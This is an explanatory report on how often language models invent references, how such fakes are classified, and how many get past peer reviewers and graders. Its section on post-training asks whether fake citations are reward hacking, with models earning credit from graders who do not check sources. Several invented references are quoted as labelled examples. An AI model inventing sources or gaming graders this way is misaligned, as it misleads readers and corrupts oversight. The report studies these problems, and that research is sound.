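# How reliably expert reviewers catch fabricated citations and invented sources

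## What is a fabricated citation, and what does it mean to catch one?

A reference is fabricated if no paper, book or court decision has the title, authors and place of publication it gives. People have long invented sources, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the problem much bigger because they can produce a correctly formatted bibliography on any topic in seconds, whether or not the works in it exist. Invented sources have since turned up in conference papers, court filings, government reports and consultants' work, often after an expert had approved the document. Much of the research literature calls them hallucinated citations. The word "fabricated" does not imply intent here, since an author who pastes in a chatbot's bibliography may not know that some of the works in it don't exist.

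### The parts of a reference

A scholarly reference has five main parts: the authors, the title, the venue (the journal or conference where the work appeared), the year, and an identifier that leads to the work. The best-known identifier is the DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article. Papers on the preprint server arXiv have their own numbers. In *CiteAudit*, a benchmark for reference-checking software, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) call a citation hallucinated when no authoritative record matches all of these parts. They ignore differences in capitalisation, formatting slips and missing page numbers if a reader can still identify the work.

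*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) illustrates the difference between a human mistake and a fabricated citation with a real article, "Deep learning", which Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published in *Nature* in 2015. Citing it as "Deep leaning" by "Geoff Hinton" is a human mistake, and readers can still find the article. A citation to "Samuel LeCun Jackson" in "Science & Nature", 2021, is fabricated because it matches no real article.

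Studies differ on where to draw the line between a fabricated citation and a mistaken one. Shi and colleagues count a reference with a missing author as hallucinated. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, a study of reference lists in computing education papers, do not, because people also leave out co-authors. This was the most common author error they saw. They counted a reference as fabricated only if it contained information they could prove false, and they confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references. A looser rule would have given a much larger number from the same papers, so counts from different studies are comparable only if the studies use similar rules.

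### Why a model gets each part plausibly wrong

A language model writes by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from patterns in its training text. Without a search tool, it can't look up a reference, so it generates one the same way it generates any other sentence. Whether each part of the reference is correct depends largely on how often that part appeared in the training text.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. The model reproduced the records of heavily cited papers most accurately, and many of those with more than roughly 1,250 citations came out almost word for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than the other details. Co-authors and journal names began to come out right only at around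 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed erratic even for famous papers. This makes sense because blogs and lecture notes repeat a paper's title and lead author, while page numbers appear in little besides reference lists. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model fills in a year when research on the topic was active.

The model can get a citation wrong even when the paper is well known. For a paper on generative adversarial networks with more than 19,000 citations, it gave a largely correct author list but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. Neither of the lead author's two similarly named papers has that phrase in its title.

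Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this test in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, using 108,000 references that nine open-weight models wrote from memory. Every model got author names wrong more often than any other part. When asked for fifteen references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the strongest of the nine, got the authors right in 13%, the venue in 39%, the title in 40%, the year in 41% and the DOI in 54%. All parts were right in only 8%. The team also trained simple classifiers to detect errors from the model's internal activity. A classifier trained on one part of the reference did little better than chance on the others, so a correct title is weak evidence that the names beside it are correct.

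These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and many current systems search the web before they answer. However, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with real search results still invented 3–13% of the web addresses they gave.

### The kinds of fabricated reference

Most of the examples here come from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned papers accepted at the 2025 conference. Shmatko and colleagues published 100 fabricated references from those papers, with a note on what is wrong in each.

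The simplest kind of fabricated citation is wholly invented. One NeurIPS paper cites J. Smith and A. Patel, "Leveraging large language models for financial forecasting", in the *International Journal of Financial Technology*, but neither the article nor the journal exists.

A chimeric reference is a fabricated reference assembled partly from details of real publications. The term comes from *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), an audit of survey papers about language models. Each part looks plausible, and some parts are genuine, but no publication has them all. Another NeurIPS paper credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with "DeepFM", a method for predicting clicks, at the ICLR conference in 2015. Kingma and Ba did publish a famous paper there that year, but it was about a training algorithm called Adam, and other people wrote the real DeepFM paper. Denny and colleagues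 found a subtler case, in which the title, venue and DOI all belong to one real paper on AI code generation and only the authors are wrong. The three people named are prominent in the field, which makes the entry look more trustworthy to readers who know the field well.

Sometimes the only genuine part of a fabricated citation is the identifier, which belongs to a different work. For example, a NeurIPS paper cites "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks" with five authors and an arXiv number that opens an unrelated paper. This is still a chimeric reference by the definition above, but it deserves its own name because a reviewer who only checks that the link opens a paper will miss the fabrication.

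The crudest fabricated citations contain unfilled placeholders. One accepted paper credits a driving benchmark to "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a note that the address or arXiv number is "to be updated".

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted all 100 NeurIPS references into five categories.

| Ansari's category | References out of 100 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
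| Total fabrication | 66 | Authors, title, venue and identifier all invented |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | Real and invented parts mixed |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A working identifier that belongs to another work |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2 | Template text left unfilled |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A plausible invented title as the main flaw |

Ansari coded the references alone, with no second reader to measure agreement, and concedes that the line between total fabrication and partial corruption can be ambiguous. Each reference could also have only one main category, based on its most obvious flaw. Ansari recorded a hijacked identifier as a secondary flaw in 29 more references and a plausible invented title in 63 more. The 4% and 1% figures are therefore poor measures of how common those features are.

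A second reader might also have questioned one of Ansari's inferences. Ansari traces a fabricated citation in a NeurIPS paper called "NFL-BA" to an older preprint and suggests that a model had learned it from polluted training data. The preprint has the same title and concerns the same technique, so it looks like an early draft of the same paper, and the citation may have stayed in the bibliography between versions.

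The bigger limitation is that the sample holds only fakes flagged by GPTZero's software, which looks for references it cannot find online. This probably favours wholly invented references over real titles with the wrong names. Denny and colleagues looked for both real titles with mismatched authors and titles that matched nothing, and 17 of their 30 fakes mixed real and invented parts. İlter judged nine of thirteen to be similar mixtures. Both samples are small and come from other areas of computer science, but they are reason enough not to treat "two thirds are wholly invented" as a general fact.

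An author may have had a real source in mind even when the entry is invented. One NeurIPS paper on the list cited "Mineclip", and its authors replied that the reference should have pointed to a real 2021 paper, "Mine your own view". The two entries have the same first author but very little else in common.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

An unsupported citation is a different fault, in which the source is real but does not say what the writer claims. The reference itself may be correct in every detail. Researchers made unsupported citations before chatbots existed. Denny and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of studies of course pass rates, which found that authors had not always accurately reported the conclusions of the papers they cited.

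The two faults need different checks. An existence check means looking up whether a work with the cited title, authors, venue and identifier exists. Even when done perfectly, it won't catch a real source that doesn't support the claim. That takes a support check, which means opening the source and reading it to see whether it backs the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, classed cited pages as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it.

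### Four measures of detection

A reviewer catches a fabricated reference by flagging that specific entry as fake. Rejecting the paper for another reason, such as weak experiments, does not count. If a reviewer receives 100 references, 10 of them fabricated, and flags eight, six of them correctly, the reviewer has caught six fabrications, missed four, and wrongly flagged two real references.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
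|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Real | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of fabricated references that the reviewer flags (6 of 10, or 60%). The false alarm rate is the share of real references that the reviewer wrongly flags (2 of 90, or 2.2%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (6 of 8, or 75%). The base rate is the share of all references that are fabricated (here 10%). If the authors remove every flagged reference, four of the ten fabricated ones remain, a survival rate of 40%.

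Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With catch rate *c*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the same reviewer checks 1,000 references with the same number of fakes, ten, the base rate falls to 1%. The reviewer still catches six, but now raises about 22 false alarms among the 990 real references. Precision drops from 75% to 21%, although the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. Most flags are now wrong, and someone has to spend time clearing them.

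In İlter's audit, a first automatic pass marked 49 of 9,012 checkable references as candidate fabrications. İlter later judged 13 references to be fabricated, five of which were among the 49. The first pass therefore had a catch rate of 38%, a precision of 10% and a false alarm rate of about 0.5%. The base rate of fabrication was 0.14%. The true catch rate could be lower, because the first pass compared titles but not authors, and İlter did not review the verified references by hand. A reference with the right title and DOI but the wrong names would have counted as verified.

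Every count of fakes in published work has the same problem. All 100 of the NeurIPS references got past the reviewers, but nobody knows how many others the reviewers caught and had removed, or how many GPTZero missed. Calculating a catch rate requires the number of fakes caught and the number missed, and a count of published fakes gives only part of the number missed. The dependable way to get both numbers is to give reviewers material in which someone already knows which references are fake, for instance because they planted them. Planted fakes are called seeded references.

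### Three settings, and the cost of a miss

Experts come across fabricated references in three main settings. In peer review, other researchers, usually unpaid, judge a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. In courts and official reports, the readers are judges, opposing lawyers, civil servants and clients. More recently, AI companies have begun paying specialists to grade the output of language models, usually against a written rubric or by picking the better of two answers.

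A miss in the first two settings leaves a document with a fabricated citation in circulation. In the third, it can also change the model. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the graders' judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. If a grader mistakes an invented reference for a real one, the answer gets credit for good sourcing, while an honest answer stating that no source was found gets no such credit. Over many such judgments, training pushes the model towards inventing convincing sources.

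Some evidence suggests that citations sway judgments in this way. Miroyan and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public, who compared pairs of answers from chatbots with search. Voters preferred answers with more citations. In a subset of 800 conversations where the team checked what the cited pages said, irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, and the voters were not hired experts.

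Experts may be harder to impress with citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. A one-standard-deviation rise in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same rise in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In a second, much smaller dataset, graders who had or were working towards doctorates also marked answers down when the citations did not match the reference list. Neither analysis covered invented sources. Graders can spot a mismatch by reading the answer alone, but an invented source with a tidy entry in the reference list is usually discovered only when somebody looks it up.

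## How often do language models invent references?

Later work usually starts from the figures in Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). In April 2023, they had the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT each write short literature reviews on 42 broad topics, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. The prompt asked for a paper of about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources. They searched for all 636 works in the bibliographies and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 had invented 18% of its 414. Of the 23 book chapters GPT-4 cited, 70% did not exist.

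Those models are long out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that these two rarely fabricate citations, though some other models still do. They tested whether 50 published findings about language models still hold for 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The 55% figure is among the findings they call "expired", meaning that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. That could still be a rate of 11%, and the effect can stay strong in individual models.

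The prompts are also easy because they ask about broad subjects and let the model choose which works to cite, so it can stick to famous ones. According to Queen and Zou, hallucination in niche subjects has weakened but not disappeared.

### Recent models without search

Models invent references much more often on a harder task, even models released in 2026. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. The models invented a reference in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. The rate was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026 and highest, at 98.4%, for the smallest model, Ministral 3B.

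This task leaves the model little freedom, because the passage calls for a particular kind of source. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fake that the team had found in print, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. The models hardly ever repeated the earlier fake, and when they fabricated a reference for one of these passages, they generally made up a new one.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10.2% of responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered, and it invented a reference in 13.0% of its responses. Opus 4.8 therefore did better across all responses, but Sonnet 4.5 invented a smaller share of the references it supplied, which is the measure that should matter to a reader who sees only the finished bibliography.

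Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, ran a much larger test in computer science. They asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields and got 331,809 usable ones. Their software searched for each title in a computer science bibliography, then in Google Scholar, then on the open web. It counted a reference as invalid if no title it found was more than 90% similar. By this measure, 50.3% of the references were invalid. The team checked 400 of the invalid ones by hand and agreed with the software on 392.

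| Model | Developer | Invalid references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 14% |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 22% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | Moonshot | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 46% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 59% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 72% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | ByteDance | 79% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 80% |
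| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 87% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | Tencent | 95% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the failures came from the prompt. Every reference Grok 4 Fast gave in the field of artificial intelligence was invalid, and most combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt. The number of references per request made no consistent difference.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited ten models on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models produced 69,557 citations, and the share that Naser's software could not match to a real work ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. That share fell from 45.3% in GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% in its successor, GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% in Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% in Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many citations as GPT-4o-mini to the same prompts,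 so part of its improvement may come from citing more selectively.

All three studies tested DeepSeek V3.1. It invented 14% of its references in Xu and colleagues' test and 29% in Naser's, and it named a real paper with a working identifier in only 45% of its responses in Topaz and colleagues' test. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, invented a larger share in Xu and colleagues' test (46%) than in Naser's (34%). A model's rate on one task is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

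### Obscure topics and recent papers

Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalls heavily cited papers best, which suggests that models should invent more references on less familiar subjects. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested this within mental health in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three disorders, one general and one on digital treatments. The model invented 4 of 68 references on major depression (6%), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%).

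For binge eating disorder, fabricated references were more common in the specialised review, which asked a narrower question (11 of 24), than in the general one (6 of 36). Across all three disorders, the difference between general and specialised reviews was too small to rule out chance. The study has only one review for each combination of disorder and question, and its statistical tests treat the 176 references as independent observations although they come from six documents. The results are therefore less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

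In the much larger computer science benchmark, the share of invalid references also varied by subject, from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries, averaged over the 13 models. When Xu and colleagues repeated the same request, real titles recurred much more often than invented ones. About half of the real titles from GPT-5 were repeats, compared with 4% of its invented ones. The most repeated titles were famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a network for analysing medical images.

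The share of invalid references rose steadily with the publication year the 13 models gave, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because a model can't learn about papers published after its training data ends. But the rise begins long before that cutoff, probably because newer papers have had less time to be mentioned elsewhere.

Naser found the same pattern by changing the wording of the request. The models invented 74.1% of the references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" ones and 55.0% when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. All ten models did worse on recent work. Both figures are well above the 42% average for all the citations in the audit, so they must describe only some of the prompts, and the gap between them is more informative than either figure. This is a problem for people who use a chatbot to catch up on a field, because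 they most need the newest papers.

### Asking for citations

Naser also gave the models the same topics without asking for references, and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers. Models mostly invent references because someone has asked for them. It is less clear whether training makes them more likely to invent a reference when they don't know a real one.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied this with a pre-registered experiment, in which the hypotheses and analysis plan were recorded before any model answered a question. A language model starts as a base model, which only continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example answers and human preferences. Naboulsi took three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, and OLMo 2) and compared each base model with versions from three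 successive stages of its post-training.

The 12 versions answered 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation because the work in question did not exist. Each question came with four different prompts:

- a neutral one
- one that asked for at least two citations
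- one that said uncertainty was better than a wrong citation
- one that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources

Naboulsi then estimated the share of answers that cited at least one fabricated work or real work that did not support the claim. Asking for citations raised that share from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models but lowered it from 9% to under 1% in the base models.

A longer answer has more room for citations, so the fourth prompt was meant to separate the effect of length from the effect of asking for citations. Post-trained models still gave bad citations 28 percentage points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a long answer. These figures include a correction that Naboulsi made to the checking procedure during the study. Under the procedure as first registered, the gap is 13 points and the 74% becomes 57%, so the direction is the same but the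 size of the effect is uncertain.

The rate is low for base models because they hardly cite anything. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the finished assistant. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which fabricated more when asked for citations.

"Reward hacking" in the title means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. The suspected cause here is training on the judgments of graders who don't check sources. Naboulsi predicted that, if this were the cause, fabrication on obscure questions would rise most steeply with post-training, because the incentive to invent a source is strongest there. Fabrication rose steeply on all three kinds of question, but the rise was not reliably steeper on the obscure ones (odds ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.21).

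In a separate test, a simple scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. This could be a result of reward hacking, or of post-trained models following instructions to produce citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and checking whether fabrication changes.

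The experiment covered no closed models, such as GPT or Claude, and its models are small by current standards. Its rates are per answer, so they can't be compared with the per-reference rates of the other studies. The third prompt suggests an easy precaution, which is to tell the model that it may be unsure. Under that prompt, the 12 versions gave citations in 32% of their answers, compared with 68% under the neutral prompt.

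### With search switched on

Language models still invent web addresses when they can search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports rates of 3–13% across ten search-equipped systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 3.0%. The "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest, at 13.3%. OpenAI's deep research system had a rate of 3.5%, so long reports need not have a high rate. But the Gemini system gave 113 addresses per question on average, so each report contained about 15 invented ones.

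The share of web addresses that did not work also varied by subject. In a second set of questions, 4.0% of the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in mathematics did not work, compared with 17.4% in healthcare. These figures include addresses of real pages that have since disappeared.

The team counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy. This method overstates the rate when a real page vanished before anyone archived it, and understates it when an invented address happens to open an unrelated page. The understatement may be large for DOIs, since Linardon and colleagues found that 21 of the 33 DOIs on GPT-4o's fabricated references led to real but irrelevant articles. The team describes its 3–13% as a lower bound, but the true rate of invented addresses could be above or below that range.

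The computer science benchmark is probably weak evidence on whether search reduces invented references. Xu and colleagues ran each model with and without a setting for online search and step-by-step reasoning. With the setting on, the average invalid rate rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. However, the team reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and they warn that its setting may not have switched on the developers' own search tools. GPT-5's result also suggests that search wasn't working, because a model that was looking papers up would be unlikely to invent 59% of them.

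Legal research tools should do relatively well, because they search a database of real decisions before they answer. Naboulsi quotes a range of 17–33% for commercial tools of this kind, from a study by Magesh and colleagues (2025). That study counted answers that were wrong or that cited a source for something it did not say, so the range is not a rate of invented cases. There seems to be no newer public measurement of these products, and the 2025 figures may no longer hold.

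### What counts as fabricated

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that studies prompt models for references in different ways and check from three to more than seven parts of each reference. The most important difference in definition for the rates above is how a study classifies a real title with the wrong authors.

| Study | Counts as fabricated when | Real title, wrong authors |
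|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | No real work roughly matches both title and authors | Fabricated |
| Linardon and colleagues | No real work closely matches both title and authors | Fabricated |
| Xu and colleagues | No real title is more than 90% similar | Valid |
| Topaz and colleagues | The title matches no paper in four indexes | Not fabricated |
| Naser | A score for title, authors and year is below 80 out of 100 | Real, if the year is right |

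Naser's rule gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference with the right title and year but entirely invented authors scores 80, which is enough to pass.

Topaz and colleagues recorded author errors separately, so their data show how much the fabrication rate depends on whether those errors count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a title in 13.0% of its responses. In 76.6% it named a real paper with a working identifier, but it got the authors right in only 28.7% of those, usually because it had the first author right and made up the rest. If a real title with invented co-authors counts as a chimeric reference, this model's fabrication rate is roughly two thirds. Claude Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of the real papers it named, but it named them about as often (77.6%), so a checker who searches only for titles would see almost no difference between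 the two models.

### What a 5% rate means for a report with 40 references

Someone about to approve a document wants to know how likely it is to contain any fakes at all. Suppose that a model invents 5% of its references and a report has 40. The expected number of fakes is 40 × 0.05 = 2. If each reference is fake or real independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are real is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one fake is therefore

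1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

Even if each reference independently has only a 1% chance of being fabricated, a report with 40 references has a 33% chance of containing at least one fake.

Fake references cluster in some documents, though, so independence is a poor assumption. An obscure topic raises the risk for every reference in a document, and an author may paste in a whole list. In the mental health study, GPT-4o invented 1 of 35 references in one review and 11 of 24 in another. If every reference had independently carried the same 20% risk, a review with 35 references would have had at most one fake only about 0.4% of the time. Topaz and colleagues mention a published paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

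Clustering doesn't change the average number of fakes, but it lowers the chance that a given report has any. If half of all reports have a fabrication rate of 1% and the other half 9%, the average is still 5%, or two fakes per report, but the chance of at least one drops from 87% to 65%. If three quarters of reports have no fakes and the rest have a rate of 20%, the chance drops to 25%, and the reports with fakes contain about eight on average.

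Finding one fake is therefore more alarming when fakes cluster. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 5%, a reader who finds a fake among the 40 references should expect about two more among the other 39. In the extreme case of clustering, the reader should expect about eight more.

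## How many fabricated references get past peer reviewers?

Authors who use a chatbot remove some of its invented references before they submit a paper, so nobody can use the models' error rates alone to work out how many reach reviewers. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who look up the references in papers that have already passed review and count the ones that don't exist. These counts show that many fakes get through and that the number is rising quickly. They don't measure the share that reviewers catch, although one study follows the same papers from preprint to journal, which allows a rough calculation.

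### Biomedical journals

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models described above, published an audit in *The Lancet* with four colleagues. Their software checked 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, covering January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from the University of Minnesota, the software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the details in the reference list. It then searched four databases for the references that didn't match, and counted a reference as fabricated if none had it.

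The software could check 97.1 million references and classed 4,046 of them as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. The team put its precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be real. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers published in early 2026 (up to mid-February) it was one in 277. The sharpest rise came in mid-2024, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have reached print at about that time. The team says paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the archive covers may also have contributed.

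The true numbers are probably higher. As Practical Neurology points out, the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and the team estimated the software's precision but not the share of fabricated references it caught. Models often give invented papers no identifier, or one that leads nowhere, and the audit would have missed many such references.

A smaller count by hand supports this. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 across five large publishers and all subjects. The software ranked them from most to least suspicious, and the journalists checked the top 100. They confirmed that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 had only genuine references, and 13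 remained unclear. The 65 confirmed cases are 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the *Lancet* figure for the same year, and the true rate is probably higher because the journalists did not check the publications below the top 100.

### Counting the excess since ChatGPT

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit, which covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Three of its four sources are preprint servers, where authors post papers before or during review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). The fourth is a 10% sample of peer-reviewed papers from PubMed Central.

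Their software looked for each title in two large databases, used a language model to discard entries that weren't academic works, and tried Google Scholar for the rest. Some real references still go unmatched, for instance because the software misread the title or because no database covers the journal. The team therefore estimates the overall share of fabricated references instead of judging each one. They treat the share of unmatched references in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the ordinary error rate and count only the excess since then as fabricated. If 0.5% of references were unmatched then and 0.8% are unmatched now, they estimate that 0.3% are fabricated. The calculation holds the mix of cited journals constant, so that a shift towards poorly indexed journals isn't counted as fabrication.

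By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Projecting the trend to the end of the year gives 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections for 2025. Publication in a prestigious journal was little guarantee that a paper's references were real. Among the PubMed Central papers, rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, but in between they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

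This estimate is hard to reconcile with the *Lancet* audit. Both teams studied PubMed Central, where papers have about 51 references each. An excess of 0.27% therefore means more than 1,000 fakes per 10,000 papers, whereas Topaz's team found 51 fakes per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. A difference of a few months can't explain a twentyfold gap. The *Lancet* method misses fakes without an identifier, while Zhao and colleagues' method counts anything that has made references harder to match since 2022, including causes unrelated to chatbots. *Nature*'s 1.6% of publications would mean a few hundred fakes per 10,000 papers if each affected paper had one or two. All three show the number rising, but its level in biomedicine is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

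All of these methods also start from titles or identifiers, so they are poor at catching chimeric references that pair a real title with invented authors. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), a study of leading conferences, does count a reference as hallucinated when its author list is substantially wrong.

### Computer science conferences

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and the papers are free to download, which makes them easy to audit. In the second part of their study, Xu and colleagues ran their software on 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and found that 1,301 were real academic works and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid and appeared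 in 604 papers (1.07% of the total). Of these references, 603 were untraceable and 136 had serious errors such as a wrong title.

The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. So more than half of the 2025 rate already existed before chatbots. One paper from the 2022 USENIX Security conference, held before ChatGPT's release, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper. Sixteen other papers cite AugMix, a well-known method, under the wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced this error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website many of these conferences use for reviewing.

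The increase was much steeper in natural language processing research. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences in 2024 and 2025. The researchers used software to flag references to arXiv or to conferences in the field whose titles it couldn't find, then checked the flagged references in 2,950 papers. They stopped checking a paper once they found one fake, so they counted affected papers, not fake references. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP 2025, the last of the six conferences, had 154 of them. Nearly 70% of those 154 were in its two most selective tracks, so lax reviewing at workshops can't explain the rise.

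Computing education has a similar rate. Denny and colleagues looked at 5,225 papers published since 2021 and found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

Shmatko and colleagues at GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and reported finding hundreds of fabricated references. They published a list of 100, which came from either 51 or 53 papers (their article gives both numbers). At least three reviewers had read each paper. In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026), the conference's board says that NeurIPS had told its reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations.

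The other scan covered papers still under review at ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, ran the software on 300 submissions. It flagged 90, and human checkers confirmed at least one fake reference in 50 of them.

| Audit | Papers | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.6% (includes serious title errors) |
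| Sakai and colleagues | Three language conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2026 | 2.3% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% |
| Esau and colleagues | ICLR submissions, 2026 | 17% |

GPTZero sells the checker it used in both scans, and ICLR later hired the company to screen submissions. Each entry on its lists is public, so anyone can check whether the cited paper exists. The 17% figure is harder to check because it depends on how the company picked the 300 papers, which Esau and colleagues call only "a sample set". If they were typical, more than 3,000 of the roughly 20,000 submissions would contain a fake, but ICLR's chairs told Naddaf and Quill that only about 1,000 had even a flagged reference. The sample was probably unusual, or the company and the chairs used different criteria.

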